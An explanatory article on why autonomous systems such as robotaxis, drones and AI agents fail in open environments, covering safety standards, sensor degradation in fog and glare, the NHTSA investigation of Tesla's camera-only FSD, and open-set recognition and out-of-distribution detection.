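# Vulnerabilities of autonomous systems in open environments

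## Autonomous systems and open environments

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and AI agents (programs that use a language model to browse, write code or send messages for someone). These systems fail for ordinary reasons, such as a broken cable, and for reasons specific to machines that must interpret their surroundings. Dirt may cover a lens, an object may resemble nothing in the training data, someone may alter a road sign to fool a camera, or a street party may fill a road that the designers expected to carry cars. Engineers can limit and test for such failures far more easily in a closed environment than in an open one. In a closed environment, the designers list the relevant conditions and enforce them, while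 an open environment contains objects, events and people that they can neither fully list nor control.

An autonomous system can be safe in a controlled environment. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record. Barriers keep people off the track, and signals control the other trains. Problems arise when machines work in complex, changing and partly hidden surroundings, towards goals that nobody has fully specified. "Drive from York to London" is one such goal. A human driver fills in the details on the way, and a driverless car needs software that does the same.

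### The loop, on one robotaxi trip

As a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver) carries a passenger across a city at dusk, its software repeats the same loop many times a second.

An autonomous system first senses its surroundings. Cameras record light, while radar and lidar send out radio and laser pulses and time the echoes to measure distances. These measurements have gaps. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions radar pulses that never return, the finite range of every sensor, and objects hidden behind other objects.

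Recognition turns the measurements into objects, such as a cyclist, a kerb or a bus, each with a position and a speed. A robotaxi failed at about this stage while following an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected both halves, but its tracking software kept the front half and ignored the back half, which the car then hit.

Prediction estimates where each thing will be in the next few seconds. Our robotaxi passes a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step out. Software that predicts only the movements of people it has already detected makes no prediction for this pedestrian.

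Planning then picks a path and a speed, and action carries them out through the steering and brakes. The car's movement gives the sensors a new scene to measure, and the loop starts again. An error in one stage can therefore affect later stages and the next pass through the loop. In an accident that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit them. After the robotaxi stopped, its software lost track of the pedestrian and planned to pull over to the side, which would have been reasonable on an empty street. The car dragged the pedestrian along underneath as it moved.

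McDermid and colleagues use a four-step version of this loop that combines recognition and prediction into one step, "understand". They separate errors in the machine's model of the world from decisions that would be bad even if the model were perfect. The dragging was mostly the first kind of failure. A clear case of the second is a driving system recalled in the United States because its manufacturer had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which better sensors would not have prevented.

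### From the fenced robot to the public street

A welding robot in a fenced cell also runs a loop, but its designers can make their assumptions true. They fix the lighting, the type of part and its position. To keep people out of reach of the moving arm, they install a fence and a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. The risk of a person being within reach then depends on the reliability of the fence, the switch and the maintenance routine, which engineers know how to measure.

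No one can fence off a public street in the same way. The robotaxi's operator can choose the district and the hours, and can keep the cars off the road when it snows. Engineers record such choices as the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. Even within those limits, the operator does not control who crosses the road, what falls off a lorry or where the fire brigade parks.

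Most other systems operate in environments more open than the cell but less open than the street. A drone inspecting a pipeline in reserved airspace meets few other aircraft but is still exposed to wind. A household robot moves slowly and usually meets the same few people, but each home is furnished differently, and owners rearrange the furniture without the manufacturer's knowledge. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows how small details can matter, using the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" and "doors" among the things it will meet. The list doesn't distinguish translucent doors, which some sensors, including lidar, may not detect.

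AI agents do not fit neatly on this range, because their surroundings consist of text and software. An agent confined to a test computer with no network connection is in something like a fenced cell. If the same agent has a web browser and an email account, strangers write much of what it reads.

Openness therefore depends on both the machine and where it operates. McDermid and colleagues note that a humanoid robot helping in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory but have different hazards and need different protections.

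### A broken part, a functional insufficiency, an attack

A car may fail to brake for a pedestrian because its camera is dead, because its camera works but its software cannot pick out a person in the dark, or because someone has broken into its computer. These causes need quite different remedies, so the car industry has a separate standard for each. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts, including software faults. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) wrote ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), for cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities.

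ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit of the technology, such as the range of a sensor. The weakness has no effect until a triggering condition occurs. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to it are the triggering condition.

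In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) trace a hypothetical collision with a pedestrian hidden between parked cars back to a gap in the car's specification. The specification omits hidden areas that may contain people, so the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. A pedestrian standing in such an area is the triggering condition. The hazardous behaviour is keeping to the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake, and the collision follows if the person steps out. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the size of the risk depends on how often the source of the hazard appears, how long the car spends in places where it could hurt someone, and how likely it is that somebody regains control in time. These quantities may be correlated. A street lined with parked cars outside a school has both more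 hiding places and more children, so multiplying two separate averages would understate the risk.

The boundaries of this classification are not sharp. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. Duplicating a part therefore helps against breakage, but two identical cameras share the same blind spot. A road sign repainted to mislead a camera is harder to classify, because the act is hostile but the failure is in perception, and the vandal has not touched the car's computer. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the definitions are also circular, since hazardous behaviour is defined in terms of functional insufficiency and triggering condition, which are both defined in terms of hazardous behaviour. This hardly matters when explaining an accident that has happened, but it matters more when counting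 insufficiencies in advance, because two teams may disagree about which behaviour is hazardous.

### The four areas, and the one that nobody can measure

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort the situations a car may meet into four areas, based on whether the engineers know of the situation and whether the car behaves hazardously in it. The examples here do not come from the standard.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
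|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight, for whom the car stops | Low sun at a junction where engineers have seen the camera fail |
| **Unknown** | An odd carnival float that the car would have passed safely anyway | A bus with a pivot in the middle, if no engineer has yet thought of one |

Engineers have to redesign the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk from known hazardous situations (area 2 in the standard) is acceptable. They have to search for unknown hazardous situations (area 3) and test statistically. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), explicitly addressing these unknown situations was the new idea in the standard's earlier edition.

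Nobody can measure area 3 directly, because identifying a situation in order to count it makes it known. Engineers can drive the car and record how often it does something dangerous that they had not predicted. This gives a rate per kilometre for the roads they drove, but not the number of situations still undiscovered. A test drive without surprises is equally consistent with there being almost no unknown hazards and with there being thousands, each too rare to have turned up yet. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that the standard has no metric for the size of the hazardous set and instead suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

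The size of the areas would be the wrong target anyway. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not risk. One common scenario that kills people poses more risk than a hundred rare ones that cause minor damage.

### What openness does to bounds and tests

Here, a bound is a justified upper limit on how often or how badly a system fails, and a test is evidence from a sample of conditions. A bound for a self-driving car applies to all the driving it will do, so justifying one from tests requires some reason to think the results also hold for driving the tests did not cover.

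For example, an emergency brake that activates falsely can cause a collision from behind. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes how to derive a limit on false braking under ISO 21448. False braking should happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles in a country cover M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, humans average one per B = M / A kilometres. With invented figures of 500 billion kilometres and 100,000 collisions, the limit is one false braking per 5 million kilometres. Engineers make the limit stricter by using the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, and may add a safety factor. They then count how often false braking occurs in test drives.

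The count supports the bound only under a statistical model, here the Poisson distribution, which assumes that false brakings occur independently and at a constant average rate. These assumptions fail in several ways in an open environment, whereas designers can partly enforce them in a closed one.

Hawkins and colleagues state that an exhaustive specification of operating conditions is impossible for a place like an urban street, because there are too many possible scenarios. Adding detail, such as dividing "people" into "adults" and "children" or specifying the material of every wall, soon produces too many combinations to analyse. Some situations that nobody has assessed will therefore fall within an autonomous car's stated operating conditions, where it is supposed to be safe. If the hazards also form a heavy tail, meaning very many kinds that are each rare but together make up a large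 share of the risk, removing them one at a time reduces the risk slowly.

The frequency of events on a street can change when a city legalises electric scooters, a school opens, or a tram line closes for a year. Test kilometres driven before the change then no longer represent current conditions, and the model's assumption of a constant rate is wrong. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that, under the standard, engineers may have to reconsider a risk evaluation they had already passed if traffic rules or environmental conditions change.

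**Other people respond to the machine, and some of them are hostile.** Pedestrians may step out more boldly once it is common knowledge that robotaxis stop, whereas a falling branch is as likely to land in front of one car as another. Failure rates measured under ordinary conditions no longer apply when someone is attacking the system. If a camera fails on one sign in ten million, that is reassuring only while signs turn up by chance, because an attacker who has found the sign can put it up on every corner.

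**Stopping is not always safe.** When something goes wrong in the robot cell, cutting the power removes most of the danger, so stopping limits the harm from any failure, even an unforeseen one. A car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a safe place. But a stopped robotaxi may block a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74, according to Koopman and Widen, who add that none definitively led to an injury. A drone with a failing battery cannot just stop in the air, and an AI agent that halts halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before it started. The harm that the fallback itself can cause therefore needs its own limit.

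Measures that limit the severity of accidents are more reliable in unforeseen situations than measures that limit their frequency. A delivery robot that physically cannot exceed walking pace will hit people gently even in situations its designers did not imagine. This approach does not suit every system, since a taxi limited to walking pace would be of little use.

### What the driver used to do

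Koopman and Widen trace much of this vulnerability to the absence of a human driver. Engineers have usually called a system safe "in a given environment" and relied on human judgement to keep it there, as pilots are expected to avoid extreme weather. Without a driver, the machine takes on four of the driver's duties, most of which were never written into any specification. It must handle objects and events its designers did not foresee, and it must detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for and respond sensibly. It must also fit in with systems other people run, such as a fire scene or a half-closed road, and stay within legal and ethical limits even where breaking them might reduce the number of accidents.

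Noticing is perhaps the hardest of these. Software trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing may miss a construction worker directing traffic, and may get no signal that its training data had this gap. A planner may treat the tape around an accident scene as flimsy plastic that is harmless to hit. That is physically correct, but the tape is there to keep vehicles out, and at least one robotaxi has dragged such tape down the street.

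*Redefining Safety* proposes treating safety as a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one, and no longer confining the safety argument to a given environment. A system that halved road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths would pass a test of total risk, but many people would rightly refuse to call it safe. The paper's evidence is a collection of incidents with no record of distance driven, so it yields no failure rate and no comparison with human drivers, who, as the paper acknowledges, make all the same mistakes. The incidents are enough for an argument about definitions, because if blocking an ambulance is a recurring loss that falls outside the usual meaning of an unsafe event, that meaning is too narrow.

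It is less clear how a developer could show safety without reference to an environment. Hawkins and colleagues propose a workable approach in which developers make one safety argument for operation inside the defined conditions and another for operation outside them, including evidence that the machine can detect the boundary. Remote staff can also take back some of the driver's duties, but Koopman and Widen regard this as an interim measure because a large fleet is economical only if people rarely have to intervene.

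Nolte and colleagues go further and argue that some of the uncertainty will always remain. Building on earlier work by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, they trace it to the environment, which is unpredictable and incompletely understood; the observations, which are noisy and partial; and the system, which is itself complicated. Better sensors reduce the uncertainty in the observations, and adding hidden areas to the specification would remove the particular gap in the parked-car case. Developers can reduce the uncertainty from the environment but never eliminate it, because they cannot foresee every situation a car will meet over its life. These problems do not depend on machine learning, and a car running entirely on hand-written rules would face them too.

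This argument is conceptual and its example is made up, so it supports only limited conclusions. A risk that engineers cannot eliminate may still be very small, and the car standards require only the absence of unreasonable risk. The standards differ mainly on when developers must have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. ISO 21448 provides for monitoring in service, but on Koopman and Widen's reading it assumes that developers will have done this by the day of release. UL 4600, a safety standard specific to autonomous vehicles, allows for substantial uncertainty on that day and requires developers to keep measuring and correcting afterwards. If Nolte and colleagues are right, UL 4600 reflects the uncertainty more accurately, and a bound stays provisional for as long as the cars are on the road. They conclude that when evidence from the field shows that developers underestimated a serious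 risk, the operator should be prepared to ground the whole fleet until it has a fix.

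## Sensor failures from weather, light and dirt

Fog, low sun and dirty lenses are known hazards that engineers can reproduce in a test chamber. Tests could establish the distance at which a sensor still detects a certain object in certain conditions, and engineers could derive a safe speed from that distance. These limits can hold in a warehouse, where the operator controls the lamps and sweeps the floor, but they may not hold on a road, where conditions can change within a hundred metres and combine in ways that nobody has tested.

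The later stages of the loop cannot catch a perception error. Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that planning software has nothing to check the machine's model of the world against. Bad weather can make that model omit a real object, put it in the wrong place, or include one that does not exist.

### What the weather does to each sensor

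A camera records how much light reaches each pixel. Fog blocks some of the light coming from an object and adds stray light from elsewhere, so distant objects fade into grey. Glare from a low sun can push pixels past their maximum, where they record the same white whatever is behind the glare, so no later processing can recover a pedestrian standing there. A shorter exposure preserves the bright parts of the picture but turns the shadows black. Molloy and McDermid note that cameras perform poorly in low light and, unlike human eyes, have trouble with scenes that mix very bright and very dark areas. To compensate, manufacturers merge several exposures into one picture. Mud or a raindrop on the lens spoils the same patch of every frame until something removes it.

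Radar measures an object's distance and, from the change in the echo's frequency, its speed towards or away from the car. Car radar typically uses a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens the signal. Raindrops are millimetres across and scatter it more. In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, the echo from a car 100 m ahead loses roughly a third of its power, which is usually tolerable. A layer of wet snow on the antenna cover can weaken the signal much more. Radar's main weakness, even in clear weather, is that it measures direction coarsely, so a stationary car under a bridge is hard to tell from the bridge.

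A satellite positioning receiver measures when signals arrive from at least four satellites and works out its position from the differences. Rain and fog hardly affect these signals, but buildings, tunnels and solar storms do. If a signal reflects off a glass façade and travels 30 m farther, it arrives a tenth of a microsecond late, and the receiver places that satellite 30 m too far away. Attackers can also jam or fake the signals. Many driverless cars correct their position by matching lane markings and kerbs to a stored map. Snow can defeat this method by covering the markings, even when every sensor works perfectly.

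### Lidar in fog

Because lidar supplies its own light, it works in the dark, but in fog that light has to make the journey twice.

Suppose that the target is R metres away and that the fog weakens light at a rate a per metre. A share e^(−aR) of the pulse reaches the target. The target scatters that light in many directions, so the amount the receiver collects falls with the square of the distance, and the fog weakens it again on the way back. The received power is therefore proportional to

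e^(−2aR) / R²

In clear air, a is close to zero and the signal weakens only with 1/R², so e^(−2aR) is the fraction of the clear-air signal that the lidar still receives in fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which 5% of a light beam gets through, which makes a about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with 50 m visibility, a is about 0.06 per metre. For a target at 50 m, the exponent is −2 × 0.06 × 50 = −6, and the lidar receives about 0.25% of its clear-air signal, because 5% of the light gets through on the way out and 5% of the reflected light gets through on the way back.

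The table applies the formula to an imaginary lidar that can just detect a dark car at 200 m in clear air.

| Visibility | a (per metre) | Signal from 50 m, compared with clear air | Longest distance at which it detects the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 100% | 200 m |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 22% | 70 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 5% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.25% | 31 m |
| 25 m | 0.12 | 0.0006% | 19 m |

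A stronger laser helps little when visibility is poor. Ten times the power would extend the range from 200 m to about 630 m in clear air, but only from 31 m to 44 m at 50 m visibility.

Engineers can convert these distances into speed limits. A car travelling at 100 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 69 m to stop, so this lidar is only just adequate at 200 m visibility. At 50 m visibility, the car would have to slow to about 63 km/h. These limits are usable provided that the car has the value of a.

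The fog also reflects light back to the receiver (backscatter). According to the formula, at 50 m visibility, a surface 5 m away returns about 22,000 times as much light as the same surface at 50 m. Droplets just in front of the car can therefore produce a stronger echo than a vehicle 50 m ahead, even if they reflect only a ten-thousandth as much of the light that reaches them. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse will then report a point in mid-air and miss the vehicle. Many lidars record several echoes per pulse, and the software can choose the last one, which is more likely to come from something solid.

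Snowflakes, exhaust vapour, dust and the spray behind a lorry cause similar false returns. Software that deletes small isolated groups of points removes most snowflakes, but it may also delete a hanging cable or the few points returned from a distant cyclist. If the software deletes too little, the car brakes for a cloud of steam. Betschinske and colleagues derive a limit for this kind of false braking, but their statistical model assumes a constant average rate, which will not hold in winter.

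### From lost signal to missed objects

The formula gives the loss of signal but not the number of pedestrians the software then misses. Researchers estimate that number with corruption benchmarks. They take recordings made in good conditions, in which people have already marked the objects, and add artificial fog, snow, blur or noise at several strengths. They then run the same software on the clean and corrupted versions and compare the scores.

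In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which became a model for later tests. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, at five strengths each, to a standard collection of photographs. For each kind, they add up a network's errors over the five strengths and divide by the errors of an older network, so that the most difficult corruptions do not dominate the average. In 2023 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues applied the method to driving, using 27 kinds of corruption to test 24 systems that locate objects in three dimensions from camera or lidar data. Systems that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, while those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. Corruptions related to motion, such as errors in correcting for the car's own movement, reduced accuracy the most overall.

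Those systems are now several years old, so the results are better evidence of how detection fails than of how any current car performs. The benchmarks also mostly apply one corruption at a time, and averaging over five strengths gives light and dense fog equal weight, although one may be a hundred times as common as the other on a given road. A detector's score therefore doesn't measure how often it would fail on an actual journey.

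### How much a second sensor helps

The obvious remedy is to fit more than one sensor. If a camera and a radar each fail 0.1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail at once only one-millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001).

If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, such as wet snow covering the front of the car, the shared failures alone amount to 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Independent failures that happen to coincide add slightly less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails about 50 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Adding a third sensor that the same snow covers would leave the figure at about 50 in a million, whereas with three independent sensors it would be one in a billion. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1%, perhaps by moving one sensor behind the windscreen where a wiper can keep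 its view clear, would reduce the pair's figure to about 11 in a million.

Sensors can fail at the same time even if they don't share a part or a patch of snow. If fog takes up 1% of driving time, and each of two sensors fails 10% of the time in fog and never otherwise, each fails 0.1% of the time overall. Even if they fail independently within the fog, both are out for 1% of the foggy time. That is 0.01% of all driving time, 100 times the rate if their failures were independent across all conditions.

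A single cause can disable several sensors at once. In 2009, ice crystals blocked airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. The aircraft had more than one probe, but they were similar in design and flew through the same cloud. Molloy and McDermid cite the crash as a case of trained operators misinterpreting failed sensors, and add that car drivers get far less training.

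Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure, so Molloy and McDermid recommend combining instruments that use different wavelengths. This adds cost and computing, and the designers must also decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. A car with two sensors that brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms rarer, but blinding one sensor is then enough to hide an obstacle.

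### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

Tesla decided that radar was not worth this trouble and began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave at the time. He said that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution because people drive with eyes and brains.

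Whether radar improves or worsens the result depends on the conditions. The argument about noise has some merit, because a coarse radar that mistakes bridges for stopped cars will cause false braking, and a company may sensibly prefer one good sensor to a good one and a poor one. But the same radar could be the only sensor that detects the car ahead in fog, so the comparison has to include rates of missed objects and false alarms in both clear weather and fog.

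The comparison with human drivers is weaker because it shows only that vision can be enough to drive about as well as people do when they can see. People also crash in fog, and cameras do not yet match the eye in scenes of extreme contrast. A dazzled driver can also lower the visor, squint and slow down.

On the other side, Molloy and McDermid consider it difficult, if not impossible, for a single sensor to interpret complex traffic scenes accurately. The physics of radar in fog and the benchmark of Dong and colleagues both support using several kinds of sensor. Jalopnik overstates the case by claiming that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is about right for radar in fog and for lidar at night, but wrong for lidar in dense fog, as the calculation above shows. Radar also cannot replace a blinded camera, because it cannot read a traffic light, but it can help the car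 avoid hitting the vehicle in front while it slows down. The evidence favours using several kinds of sensor for that purpose, but does not show how many crashes they would prevent.

### The investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system

The US government is investigating the camera-only design of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is not fully autonomous because a driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Its cameras face the same glare and fog as those of a driverless car.

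The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have shown the problem, up from 2,410,002 at the start.

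The investigation concerns software that Tesla calls a degradation detection system, which it introduced when it began to abandon radar. The software should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver in time to respond. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

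A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over at 100 km/h covers 69 m in that time and another 55 m while braking hard, so the alert would have to come about 125 m before the obstacle. In fog with 100 m visibility, neither the camera nor the driver can see that far, so the software has to detect the fog itself rather than wait until it loses sight of something.

Detecting when a camera's view is obscured is difficult because an empty road and a road where haze hides a car may look much the same to the software. Molloy and McDermid warn that neural networks are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in their training data, so a high confidence score is weak evidence that the camera has a clear view. They also report that software has trouble identifying faults in a camera's analogue electronics during operation. Designers can make the detector more sensitive, but then it will also give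 false alarms on many clear days, and drivers will learn to ignore it.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear for itself, which excludes ordinary rain, handled by wipers, and darkness, handled by headlights. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise such a condition and then alert the driver, which conditions it cannot recognise at all, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

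NHTSA says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they had to step in. The agency has asked Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including a company post that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions" and a post by Musk that it can operate in all conditions.

The driver is in effect the second sensor in this arrangement, and some causes of camera failure, such as low sun, also impair the driver. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that Tesla checks the driver's attention with a camera in the cabin, and that its owner's manual warns this monitoring will not activate when the driver wears sunglasses that hide the eyes. People put on sunglasses because of the same glare that blinds the road cameras, so the monitoring can be inactive when those cameras fail.

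Tesla began to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare. If this means giving the neural network the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover what a saturated pixel never recorded, and it would do little about dust.

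The count of nine crashes does not give a failure rate for the fleet. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The distance driven was also missing, and the agency did not ask for monthly mileage in each driving mode until July 2026.

The case remained open at the last official step. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests and left the deadline for the rest at 12 August. An engineering analysis is often the last stage before a recall, according to Jalopnik, but Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline shows no recall from this case. Tesla has continued to change the software. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces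 November release notes in which Tesla claims better handling of speed in bad weather and more reliable monitoring of drivers in hats and sunglasses. Slowing down in rain is a different ability from warning a driver that the cameras are failing.

### Why laboratory ratings do not bound failures on the road

NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which its sensors detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. These figures would be useful because a sensor that fails in the laboratory will not do better outside. But a long detection distance, even if measured perfectly, does not guarantee good performance on the road.

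Fog on a road often lies in banks, unlike the roughly uniform fog in a test chamber. The total amount of fog along a lidar pulse's path determines how much the pulse weakens. A bank 25 m deep with 25 m visibility removes as much of the signal as 50 m of fog with 50 m visibility, because 2 × 0.12 × 25 and 2 × 0.06 × 50 both equal 6. A car approaching the bank may be in clear air, where an instrument on its roof would measure good visibility, yet its lidar would receive only 0.25% of the normal signal from a vehicle on the far side. The speed limit calculated from the local visibility would therefore be much too high.

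Conditions can also combine to cause failures that testing each one separately would not reveal. A thin film of road salt on a lens may be harmless under cloud but turn the whole picture white when the car turns into low sun. Six conditions (fog, rain, snow, glare, dust, and dirt on the lens), each either absent or present at one of four strengths, give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Tests of one condition at a time cover 24 of them, plus clear weather. Many combinations are rare or impossible, but engineers would need to know how often each of the others occurs on the roads in question, which varies with the season and how recently the car was washed.

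A camera leaving a tunnel also needs a moment to adjust its exposure, and a wiper does not clear the sensor between strokes. A rating measured after the sensor has settled excludes these moments.

Cars can avoid part of the problem by measuring visibility along the road ahead, for example from the farthest lane marking the camera can see, and choosing a speed to match. This accounts for both fog banks and dirty lenses, and the car doesn't need to identify which is reducing visibility. The method works less well where lane markings are worn or covered by snow, and it cannot measure fog beyond the next bend.

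## Recognising objects that were not in the training data

Even when a camera captures an object clearly, the software may have no label for it. For example, software trained to recognise only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists may ignore a horse in the road or mistake it for one of these. A bound on this kind of failure would be an upper limit on the share of unfamiliar objects that the software ignores or mistakes for familiar ones. The operator of a parcel depot can keep the list of labels complete by refusing entry to anything not on it, but nobody can do this for a street.

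### Why every object gets a label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. In most image classifiers, a neural network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z_k is the score for class k, and K is the number of classes. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, which leaves nothing for "none of these". With invented scores, the horse might come out like this:

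| | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score z | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| e^z | 2.7 | 7.4 | 403.4 |
| Probability | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.6% |

The 97.6% is the probability that the object is a cyclist, assuming it belongs to one of the three classes. It does not measure how likely that assumption is to be true. Subtracting 10 from every score would mean that the horse matches all three classes badly, but the probabilities would stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Doubling the scores would raise the cyclist's probability to 99.96%. An input very unlike the training pictures can raise the network's confidence in this way if it lies far in the direction that the network associates with cyclists.

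### Open-set recognition

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. In closed-set recognition, every class that appears in testing also appeared in training. In open-set recognition, new classes appear as well, and the classifier needs the option of rejecting an input as unknown. The paper measures how open a problem is by counting classes:

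openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system has to identify. With three training, three target and three testing classes, openness is 0%. If the three-class road system is tested on 97 classes, openness is 1 − √(6/100), or about 76%, and it approaches 100% as the number of testing classes grows.

Scheirer and colleagues' second idea, open space risk, concerns where a classifier draws its boundaries. A classifier that has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds may use a single boundary and label everything on one side "dog", including a raccoon that resembles none of the training animals. They call the region far from all known examples open space, and define open space risk as the volume of open space that the classifier labels "dog" divided by the total volume it labels "dog".

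Suppose one measured feature runs from 0 to 100, and all the training dogs fall between 40 and 50. A classifier that labels everything above 40 a dog covers 60 units, 50 of them open space, so the risk is 83%. Adding a second boundary at 55 leaves 15 units, 5 of them open, and cuts the risk to 33%. The paper's "1-vs-set machine" adds such a boundary. Putting the second boundary at 50 would remove the risk but reject a dog that measured 51, so training minimises a weighted sum of the open space risk and the errors on known examples.

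Open space risk is a ratio of volumes, so it does not measure how often a classifier fails. If every raccoon measures between 50 and 55, the classifier with a risk of 33% still labels every raccoon a dog. Scheirer and colleagues use volume because the frequencies of unknown classes are not known, and they present the formula as one possible definition.

### Measuring a detector

Much of the later work is about detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs of a kind absent from the training data. The term covers two cases. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels still apply, as when a system trained on daytime pictures operates at night. In a semantic shift, an object belongs to none of the system's classes, so every available label is wrong, as when a system with no class for horses encounters one.

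An input can also be unfamiliar to the network even though it is inside the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with road signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the network to learn it. A list of permitted roads and weather would exclude the Chinese sign but not the rare European one.

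An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report two measures of its performance. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, often written FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown inputs. Some researchers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unknown inputs that are also accepted.

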